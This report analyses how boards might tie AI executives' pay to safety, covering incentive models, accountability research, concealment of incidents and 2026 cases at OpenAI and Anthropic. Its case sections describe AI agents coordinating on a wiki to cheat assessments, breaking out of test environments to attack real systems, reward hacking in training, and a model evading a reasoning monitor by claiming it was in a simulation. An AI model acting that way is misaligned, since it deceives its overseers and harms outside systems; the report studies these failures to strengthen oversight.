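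Under their formula, the right speed bonus for the invented research lead can be zero. This happens if the company can't measure safety, she does some safety work without being paid for it, and an extra unit of safety effort is worth twice as much to the company as an extra unit of speed. A frontier developer is unlikely to go that far. The more practical lesson is that employers use rules where they can't use rewards. OpenAI's automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts is one such rule, and it applies regardless of anyone's bonus.

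Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that each task should belong to one person, and that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Taken literally, this favours a head of product with a large bonus and a head of safety on a flat salary, and counts against OpenAI's proposal to judge research leads on both kinds of task. But their result assumes that the company can separate the tasks. Whether to continue a training run is a single decision about both speed and safety, so either the person who makes it has to care about both, or somebody else needs a veto.

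Speed and safety don't always compete, because some safety work also improves the product. For such work, k is negative and a reward for speed also produces some safety. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give some reason to think that developers favour this work. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. They found no papers on safety among interacting AI systems and none on controlling models that the developer doesn't trust.

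Published papers are a crude measure of effort because companies keep some research private, and the count is now more than two years old. Still, both gaps look worse after the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together. If the pattern holds, a board should tie its safety incentives to work that doesn't improve the product, such as containment tests, because companies will probably do the safety work that improves it anyway.

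### What a clean record shows

All of this assumes that the board can measure safety effort reasonably well, which it can't do from serious incidents alone. Suppose a careful leader has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The chance of getting through four years without an incident is 96% for the careful leader (0.99⁴) and 81% for the careless one (0.95⁴).

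If a board starts out 50% confident that it has the careful kind of leader, four years without an incident should raise its confidence to only 54%. Reaching 95% would take about 71 such years.

An incident is much better evidence. If one happens in the first year, the board should be 83% confident that the leader is careless. If boards punish leaders on that basis, about one in six of those punished will have been careful. A board probably won't have even this evidence, because the chance of a serious incident in four years is only about 11%.

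METR's count and California's lawsuit each include dozens of incidents at frontier developers, so one could object that incidents are not rare. Smaller incidents give a board more data, which helps if the carelessness behind them also leads to serious incidents and if the executive has them all recorded instead of concealing some.

Noise also affects how large the safety weight should be. In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best pay rate for a task falls as its measure gets noisier, because the employee bears more risk for the same effort. A board that relies on incident counts therefore has reason to keep the safety weight small, but a small weight may have no effect on the executive's choices.

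Better evidence would solve this problem. Holmstrom showed in 1979 that an employer should use any additional measure that gives information about the employee's effort beyond what existing measures give, and ignore any that doesn't. Economists call this the informativeness principle. The measure need not be valuable in itself. For example, a dashboard reading of 100% doesn't by itself make anyone safer, but the board may learn from it what the executive has been doing.

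This is the main theoretical argument for process measures. Suppose a careful leader has every evaluation monitored in 90% of quarters and a careless one does in 50%, with each quarter independent of the others. If a board starts out 50% confident that its leader is the careful one, a year in which every evaluation is monitored should raise its confidence to 91%. It would take about 57 years without an incident to raise it as much.

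The principle is just as useful for deciding what to leave out. If careful and careless leaders alike get all their staff through the annual safety course, the completion rate should carry no weight. If a flaw in widely used software causes incidents at every developer in the same month, comparing the executive with her counterparts at other developers removes some of the effect of bad luck from her review.

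But a measure can become less informative once money depends on it. A careless executive might turn monitoring on everywhere and assign nobody to read the alerts. The multitask problem also arises within safety work, since time spent raising the coverage figure can't be spent on what the monitors miss. A board that checked only whether OpenAI's monitoring tool was running on 27 June would have been satisfied, even though staff misjudged its alert. So even with excellent figures, the board still has to examine some decisions individually.

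### The bonus beside the equity

The effect of the safety weight also depends on the rest of an executive's wealth. For example, a hypothetical executive has a target bonus of $2 million, with a 20% weight on safety ($400,000), and owns $200 million of the company's equity. Delaying a release to test the model further would lower the value of her shares by 2%, or $4 million.

| Invented example | Calculation | Amount |
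|---|---|---|
| The most she can lose from the safety part of her bonus | 20% of $2 million | $400,000 |
| What the delay costs her | 2% of $200 million | $4 million |

Even if going ahead were certain to cost her the whole $400,000 safety part, she would still be $3.6 million better off than if she waited. Usually the loss wouldn't be certain. If the board takes the money away only after a serious incident, and more care would lower the yearly chance of one from 5% to 1%, being careful saves her an average of $16,000 a year.

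Putting equity at stake would help. If the company could cancel a tenth of her shares after a serious incident, the same extra care would be worth $800,000 a year to her. That is fifty times as much, though still well short of $4 million.

The comparison depends on how much the delay costs her. Investors might hardly notice a two-week postponement, and if it lowered the value of her shares by 0.2%, she would lose $400,000, the same amount as the safety part of her bonus. A modest safety weight could therefore influence many small decisions, such as whether to rerun a test over the weekend, even if it didn't affect the large ones.

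Equity also rewards caution. If a serious incident would take 20% off the company's value, the executive would lose $40 million, and a delay that lowered the chance of one by ten percentage points would pay for itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a related point about the ownership of fast-food restaurants. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's keep at least 90% of their sales and have a stake in the restaurant's long-term value, so they can have strong incentives to sell without neglecting the business. Managers of chain-owned restaurants typically get no incentive pay, because it might tempt them to neglect things the company finds hard to measure.

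However, shares fall only by as much as the company itself loses. A company can't pay for harm greater than its assets, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives as one of several reasons companies take too little care. Past that point, a larger disaster costs shareholders nothing more. An executive with $200 million in shares could lose all of it in a catastrophe, but she would lose the same amount whether the damage was twice the company's value or a hundred times. Trout argues for more insurance and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research. The argument about limited assets is an old one in the economics of liability.

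### Reputation, dismissal, mission and rivalry

Executives also care about things outside their contracts, such as reputation. Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to help a company attract staff and customers, and an executive's own reputation will follow her to her next job. Both give her a reason to be careful even without a review, but mainly about failures that are likely to become public. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would hurt the reputation of the whole industry. If so, the developer at fault would bear only part of the harm, and careful developers would bear some of the rest.

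The fear of dismissal may well influence an executive more than any bonus, particularly if she would forfeit shares she has not yet received. But the board can dismiss her for falling behind competitors as well as for a safety incident. It sees a competitor release a better model every few months, whereas a serious incident might never happen during her tenure. Unless the board has made clear that she can hold back a model without losing her job, the threat of dismissal could easily make her rush.

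A small safety weight can still work if the leader already cares about safety. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were each founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but warn that companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for people who do some work for its own sake. Suppose the research lead gets 0.4 of personal satisfaction from each unit of safety effort. With pay for speed at 1, she still does no safety work, because her total reward for it must exceed 0.5. A safety bonus of 0.2 raises that total to 0.6, and she puts in 0.13 units of effort, as much as an indifferent colleague does for a bonus of 0.6.

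Caring about the mission might also push an executive to move faster. If she believes her company is the most careful one, she will think it's important for the company to stay ahead, and she can sincerely believe this even while cutting a test short.

Rivalry raises the reward for speed, and no single board controls by how much. Trout describes the competition for market share in frontier AI as an existential race. If that race adds 0.5 to the research lead's reward for speed, her threshold for safety work rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and a bonus of 0.6 no longer has any effect. A board could offer a larger bonus, but it would have to raise it again whenever the race got tighter. The common limits that Altman and Brockman suggested in December might achieve more than any bonus, because they would slow competitors too.

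Trout also expects overconfidence, since the industry is young and full of start-ups with optimistic founders. An executive who thinks the chance of an incident is 1% when it is really 5% will give any penalty only a fifth of the weight she should. Raising the penalty fivefold would correct her behaviour in theory, but it would be simpler to correct her estimate, perhaps by making her defend it.

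### Explaining a decision to someone else

A review makes an executive explain herself, which could change her decisions even if little pay depended on it. Psychologists have tested this for decades, often by telling volunteers that they will have to justify a judgement and then checking how well they judge. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability had reduced people's biases in some experiments and worsened them in others. Philip Tetlock later told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical.

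In the early experiments, holding people accountable for how they reached a decision usually worked better than holding them accountable for the outcome. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that people who expected to defend their process searched for information more thoroughly and gave better-calibrated probabilities, so events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. They were also less inclined to persist with a failing project because of what they had already spent on it, a temptation an AI executive may face halfway through an expensive training run.

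One explanation is that people under outcome accountability know bad luck can ruin them, and the stress makes their thinking more rigid. People under process accountability are safe as long as they can defend what they did. They also know what to work on, whereas people judged on outcomes are told to be right, but not how.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. Volunteers in the experiments generally didn't know what the evaluator considered a good process, so they had to think of every objection a sensible person might raise. Employees usually know exactly what their employer considers a good process and can follow it without much thought. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) had built their experiment around this difference in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. Their model predicts that people who know their audience's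 views, and haven't already committed to a position, will save effort by adopting whatever position the audience finds acceptable.

Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found something similar among professionals. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised what was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

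If a research lead answers to a chief executive who obviously wants to release the model, she has a strong incentive to write the safety case he hopes to read. She would think more honestly if she answered to reviewers whose conclusions she couldn't guess. They should tell her before she makes the decision that they will ask about it, because once she has approved the run, she will mostly look for ways to defend it.

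Later tests have been more favourable to outcome accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability had an advantage when each piece counted separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Deciding whether to stop an evaluation is surely closer to the complex kind, because the meaning of an odd alert depends on other facts, such as whether the network is isolated or there has been an unexplained outage.

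*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang et al., 2017) describes the most realistic test, a forecasting tournament. Over ten months, participants answered up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. People accountable for outcomes became more accurate than people accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But people accountable for process were better at sharing knowledge in a form others could use. A mixture of the two produced better forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

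That supports judging executives on both outcomes and the quality of their decisions, but the forecasters could learn from outcomes because they saw them regularly. An executive who faces a serious incident once in twenty or a hundred years sees almost none. Outcome accountability makes more sense for things that happen every week, such as how quickly staff respond to alerts or whether her predictions about a model's behaviour come true. For catastrophes, judging her on the quality of her decisions seems better.

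The reviewers are accountable too, and that accountability may not improve their work. Hall (2015), reviewing the research since 1998, lists flawed performance evaluations among the harmful effects of accountability. A board that has to justify its ratings to shareholders or to the executive may choose the rating that is easiest to defend.

### Do leaders need a safety bonus at all?

There are reasonable arguments against formal incentives. Many leaders of frontier developers worried about AI risk long before anyone offered them a safety bonus, and their equity and reputations already give them reasons to avoid a disaster. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed wages also gives companies a reason to hesitate before paying for the parts of safety they can measure, since executives might then neglect the parts they can't.

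A bonus might even weaken the motives that leaders already have, an effect economists call crowding out. Patil and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent. A chief scientist who has spent ten years on AI safety might reasonably be insulted that the board thinks she needs $400,000 to take an interest. The bonus could also come to seem like a fee for making a bad decision. If skipping a containment test costs her the $400,000 but gains her $4 million, she might feel that losing the bonus settles the matter.

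These leaders, however, are not on fixed wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument works because the employer also removes the reward for the competing task, whereas leaving out a safety bonus leaves the leaders' equity unchanged. The research lead in the earlier example gets 0.4 of personal satisfaction from safety work. With no safety bonus, she puts 0.13 of effort into safety if her pay for speed is 0.6, and none if it rises to 1. She cares about safety as much as before and nobody has insulted her, but her attention has shifted to speed.

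The worry about distrust is easier to address, because much depends on how the board conducts the review. Patil and colleagues point out that changing a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, and that neither process nor outcome accountability has to convey disrespect. A board that asks an executive to help it understand a decision will probably get a better answer than one that orders her to defend it. It is unclear whether people with $200 million in shares would take offence at a safety weight.

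A board also can't be sure which of its leaders have the motive it fears crowding out, since the founders may have it and their successors may not. If the board still thinks a safety bonus would do more harm than good, it can tie less of the executive's pay to releasing models on time, which she is unlikely to take as an accusation.

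## When does penalising incidents hide them instead of preventing them?

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the board finds out about every serious incident. In practice, a board learns most of what it knows from the executives it is reviewing and their staff. If incidents cost an executive money, she can protect her bonus by preventing them or by hiding them from the board. Her choice depends largely on how likely somebody else is to find out.

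### Four ways to conceal an incident

An executive can hide incidents without lying, by not looking for them. Developers keep transcripts of what a model wrote and did during a task. A lab whose monitors read one transcript in a hundred will spend less and find fewer escapes than a lab whose monitors read them all.

After someone notices an incident, the lab can fail to record it. For example, an engineer might mention it to a colleague, and the two might fix the faulty setting without opening a ticket. The lab can also record the incident under a milder label, such as "network misconfiguration" instead of "model escaped its test environment". The milder label may be true, but an incident filed under it will probably never reach the board. The lab can also keep an accurate internal record and not tell the victims, the regulator or the public.

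A safety-linked review gives an executive a reason not to look for incidents, not to record them and to classify them as less serious, because each of these keeps information from the board, which sets her bonus, as well as from the public. If the board already knows about an incident, the review gives her little reason to hide it from the public. The temptation to do that comes more from the share price and the press.

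### When does reporting pay?

Suppose an incident has happened and the executive knows about it. If she reports it, she loses p. If she hides it, she loses nothing unless somebody discovers it later. The chance of that is r, and she then loses q, which covers both the incident and the concealment. Hiding therefore costs her r·q on average, and she gains by reporting only if

p < r·q.

With p at 10 and q at 50 (a unit might be $10,000 of bonus), her choice depends on r.

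| Chance of later discovery (r) | Average cost of hiding (r·q) | Cost of reporting (p) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | Hide |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 0.3 | 15 | 10 | Report |

After an embarrassing incident, a board may want to raise p, the penalty for a reported incident. If it doubles p to 20 while r, the chance that a hidden incident is discovered, stays at 0.3, the expected penalty is 15 for hiding an incident and 20 for reporting it. An executive who would have reported the incident before now has a reason to hide it. To make reporting the better choice again, the board would have to raise r above 0.4 or raise q, the penalty for a hidden incident that is discovered, above 67.

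The tougher penalty does encourage some prevention. Preventing an incident spares her the smaller of p and r·q. Doubling p raises that amount from 10 to 15, but the board stops hearing about the incidents that still happen. Raising p above 15 adds no further incentive. If r is only 0.1, preventing an incident spares her 5 whether p is 10 or 1,000.

The penalty for concealment is weaker when an executive may leave before the incident is discovered. If there is an even chance that she will have left by then, with her money out of the company's reach, hiding the incident at r = 0.3 costs her 7.5 on average, so she is better off hiding it. Deferring pay and allowing the company to claw it back can restore the penalty.

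Not looking is harder to deter than hiding, because an executive who never looked can honestly say that she didn't know. Suppose the board treats her as somewhat careless and takes 15 instead of 50. She is then better off ignorant than finding the incident and reporting it, unless the chance that it surfaces anyway is above two in three. (Finding it would also let her fix the fault and avoid the next incident, which counts in favour of looking.)

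The chance of discovery depends a good deal on the staff. If ten people know about an incident and each has an independent 5% chance of telling somebody outside the executive's control, the chance that at least one of them does is 40%. The expected penalty for hiding is then 20, so she does better to report. If the staff become frightened and the 5% falls to 1%, the chance that at least one tells drops to just under 10%. The expected penalty falls to about 5, so she does better to hide. The way a company treats people who speak up can therefore change what its executives report, even if nobody blows the whistle.

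Few executives are this calculating. Many would report an incident because other people might get hurt, and some would hide one out of panic even when they would clearly be better off reporting it. The formula is still useful for spotting a review that penalises honest reporting.

### A higher count can mean less harm

Even if nobody hides anything on purpose, the number of incidents on record is a poor guide to the number that happened. If a developer has ten incidents in a year and detects 20% of them, two go on record. If a new head of safety then reduces the number of incidents to six and raises detection to 80%, the number on record rises to about five.

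If the incidents are equally bad, harm has fallen by 40%, but the recorded count has more than doubled. A bonus based on that count would penalise her for the company's best year. It would also reward a successor who let the detection rate fall to a third, because the count would return to two even though six incidents still occurred.

To correct for this, the board needs an estimate of the detection rate. It can get one by staging escapes without warning and counting how many reach the incident log. If 16 out of 20 do, detection is about 80%, and five recorded incidents suggest about six real ones. The estimate becomes less reliable the less the staged escapes resemble real ones.

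### Injuries, medication errors and missing records

There is little evidence on whether workers hide injuries to collect rewards for low injury counts, although companies have offered such rewards for decades. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed the evidence in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). From a national survey, it estimated that 22% of manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries, while 14% rewarded safe behaviour. Experts and industry officials told the office that rewards for low rates may discourage reporting. But only two of the studies it identified had examined whether incentive programmes affect reporting, and neither found a relationship.

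Two studies can hardly rule the effect out, particularly as unreported injuries are difficult to count. Counting them requires a second record to compare with the official one. In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the legally required injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims. Contractors with a poor safety climate, meaning that their workers did not think the company took safety seriously, left 81% of eligible injuries off the logs, compared with 47% for contractors with a good climate.

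The gap between the two groups is large, but even the better contractors failed to log 47% of their injuries. The study does not isolate the effect of bonuses, and a company that neglects safety may keep bad records for many reasons. For *Accident Under-Reporting Among Employees* (2010), Probst and Estrada asked 425 employees in five relatively dangerous industries about their own accidents. The employees had reported fewer than half of them. Under-reporting was worse where the safety climate was poor or supervisors enforced the rules inconsistently.

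In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork highly had more errors on record. A colleague who observed the units without knowing these results found that nurses in some units discussed mistakes openly, while those in others expected blame and kept quiet. This suggests that the highly rated units recorded more errors because their nurses were more willing to report them. With only eight units, the pattern could be partly due to chance. Still, a hospital board that ranked managers by recorded errors might have promoted those whose nurses hid mistakes.

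Incentives can also reduce injuries. In *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance in Open-Pit Mining*, Fox, Hopkins and Anger (1987) followed two mines that gave workers trading stamps, exchangeable for goods, if they and their work group avoided lost-time injuries. Working days lost to injury fell sharply and stayed low for years. A month off work is much harder to hide than a cut hand, so the fall was probably mostly real. The mines also took stamps away from workers who failed to report an accident, so they had set both p and q in the formula.

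Outside checks can also prevent incidents. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. This suggests that workers had not merely stopped reporting small injuries, because then the count should have fallen by more than the cost.

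These results fit the reporting condition, though none of the studies set out to test it, and none followed senior executives. An injured worker knows about the injury and has to decide whether to report it, whereas a research lead usually learns of an incident only if someone tells her. Penalising her therefore has to affect reporting through the people who would tell her. If she makes everyone's bonus on her team depend on the same incident count, an engineer who finds an escape will cost his colleagues money by reporting it.

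### What OpenAI did not disclose

Frontier developers missed or did not disclose some incidents in 2026, but none of these cases shows that a performance review caused concealment. OpenAI recommended linking reviews to incidents on 28 September, after all the cases below had come to light, and there is no public evidence that pay at OpenAI or Anthropic depended on incidents at the time. The cases show how incidents go undetected or undisclosed without such a link, and a board that introduced one would start from those conditions.

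The clearest case of non-disclosure involved DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Starting in May, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for about two months, sharing ways to cheat on the tasks OpenAI was using to assess them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents.

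Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki activity for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, in a report NDTV published as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at what the company's agents had done, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that attack.

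A day after the Reuters story, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, points out that the company did not say when it had learned of it. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and one of them says it refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but did not give the date. If OpenAI filed the report promptly, it withheld the episode from the public but not from its European regulator.

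OpenAI argued in its defence that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and the argument has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents fits neither category neatly. When the categories are unclear, the people with the most to lose from a serious label may be the ones who choose the label. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, but reviewers can hold leaders to it.

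The chance of discovery varies widely between incidents like these. At Hugging Face it was close to certain. Outsiders took months to notice the wiki, even though it was public and about half of the agents' usernames suggested a connection with OpenAI. When agents break into a developer's own systems, as they also did in July, there may be no outsider who could notice. A board would most need someone other than the responsible executive to look for incidents of that kind.

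Ordinary repairs can destroy evidence as well. After the outage in early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the software repository that the company's agents had misused. According to OpenAI, this also cleared the message board the agents had been using to communicate, which the leaders handling the outage did not yet know existed. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to erase it. Still, a reviewer with only the 5 July incident ticket would have read about an outage that the team had fixed.

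In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort, including a technical report and an independent report, and that every major lab faces the same problem. No court has tested the allegations.

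### What Anthropic found late

In Anthropic's cases, the problem was mostly that the company did not look for incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. An outside partner had built the evaluations and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that the company did not begin checking its transcripts until two days after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack. He saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the April incident.

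Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The first search was incomplete too. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to save time in scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. It found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

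As far as the public record shows, Anthropic's count of recorded incidents went from zero to four over a summer when it was becoming more careful. An executive whose bonus fell with each newly recorded incident would have lost money by ordering the first search and more by ordering the second. Her bonus would have been highest if she had ignored OpenAI's troubles in July and ordered no search.

This report counts not looking as concealment, whatever the motive, but there is no sign that Anthropic avoided looking on purpose, and it disclosed what it found. Casar asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs from these evaluations, and says that Anthropic did not answer. A board conducting a safety-linked review should ask its executives the same question, because if nobody was responsible, the fault lies with whoever assigns that work.

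Anthropic also revised its view of how serious the incidents were. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It said it had wanted to disclose quickly and should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

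This looks like downgrading, since the first label was milder than the second, but the company corrected the label voluntarily and in public. If a board punishes an executive whenever a severity rating goes up, she will either delay disclosure until she is sure or stick to the original rating.

The third case at Anthropic concerns training environments, the tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning. Automated monitors flagged some of them as flawed, for instance because a model could earn the reward by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of those flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These flaws were not themselves incidents, but Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents it found.

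The most likely explanation for the dismissed flags is overwork. Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to review each flag. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If a manager's bonus depended on having few open flags, tired reviewers would have one more reason to mark flags as false positives.

Better monitors alone won't ensure that every incident is reported. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the main incidents, and its live blocking monitors did so reliably. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software repository. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated that claim as true. An executive with full monitoring coverage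 could therefore hide nothing and still report no incidents in a year when a serious one had occurred.

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told WYSO that the public relies on developers to assess their models thoroughly and report the results honestly, and that developers do neither. His criticism is too harsh on Anthropic's second search, but outsiders discovered the wiki posts, and Anthropic started looking because a competitor confessed.

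### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

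The dismissals followed a search for a leak. In early September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

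In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company also told reporters that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that their use of Signal, which was not an approved channel, was not the only reason for the dismissals.

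The researchers give a different account. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak says OpenAI gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he calls his dismissal "pretextual". OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

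Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, which is normal in an employment dispute but makes its account impossible to check. The researchers have given more detail, but they can describe only what OpenAI told them, not what its investigators found. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors, who have helped AI whistleblowers or worked at a frontier lab, side with the researchers. They stress that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after its president signed the White House accord, which promises outside evaluation. The timing looks bad for OpenAI but doesn't prove its motive.

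Neither account involves an executive's performance review. The dismissals matter here because staff who talk are one of the main ways hidden incidents come to light. In an open letter, the three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew which contacts with outside experts OpenAI permitted. Korbak said colleagues had told him this directly. This is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But employees can be deterred from speaking just by believing the researchers' account, or by being unsure about it, and their silence lowers the chance of discovery whether or not the fear is justified.

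OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside safety auditors as promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and support open discussion with outside researchers. thezvi is pleased but points out that the company would have said this whatever it thought. In his view, employees will believe it only after they see that advocating for safety doesn't hurt people's careers. One obvious way for them to check is through their performance reviews.

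Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. In November OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors, which answers the researchers' fear that it would use their dismissal to abandon such work. But thezvi says the former researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

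Under the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential material out of a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This condition keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also means that an engineer who tells Apollo about an unrecorded incident can't be sure the public will hear of it, and she may still worry about her job.

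Anthropic's rules on what employees may share are clearer, at least on paper. In October it agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, and told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as the designs of its models. OpenAI also guards its model designs, which were the subject of its leak inquiry, but an engineer at Anthropic can check the list before speaking. The three researchers asked OpenAI for similar rules in their letter, so that nobody would have to guess what they could share.

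## Does a leader's personal sign-off make a safety case more honest?

A leader can mislead her board before any incident happens by approving a safety case whose conclusions are stronger than the evidence supports. OpenAI wants the leaders in charge of a training run to be accountable for its safety case. The simplest way to do this is to have one of them sign it.

An executive who signs a safety case has reason to ask for another test, because the board will blame her if the case later proves wrong. But she also has a training run to start and competitors to worry about, so she would like the case to conclude quickly that the system is safe. The people who write the case usually work for her and know she wants that conclusion.

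An invented example shows when the first motive wins. Suppose another week of testing would cost a research lead $100,000 and would cut the chance that the case is wrong from 20% to 5%. If somebody exposes a wrong case, she loses $2 million. Let d be the chance that a wrong case comes to light. The extra week pays for itself if

0.15 × d × $2,000,000 > $100,000,

which means that d has to be above one in three.

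Incidents alone may not raise d that high. If only 10% of wrong cases lead to an incident that anyone notices, the week of testing saves her an average of $30,000, and she skips it. A reviewer who approves every case wouldn't change that, but one who reworks the argument and has a 30% chance of finding the flaw would raise d to 37%, and she would run the tests.

The board could instead raise the penalty to $10 million, which would make testing worthwhile even if d is 10%. But a larger penalty also gives her more reason to change the wording. She could replace "the model cannot reach the internet" with "we have taken appropriate steps to limit network access," which can hardly turn out to be false. If the vaguer sentence lowers d to 1%, the extra week of testing is worth only $15,000 to her, even with the $10 million penalty.

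### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). One of its main subjects was the aircraft's safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had accepted about 18 months before the fire.

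The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the ministry carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

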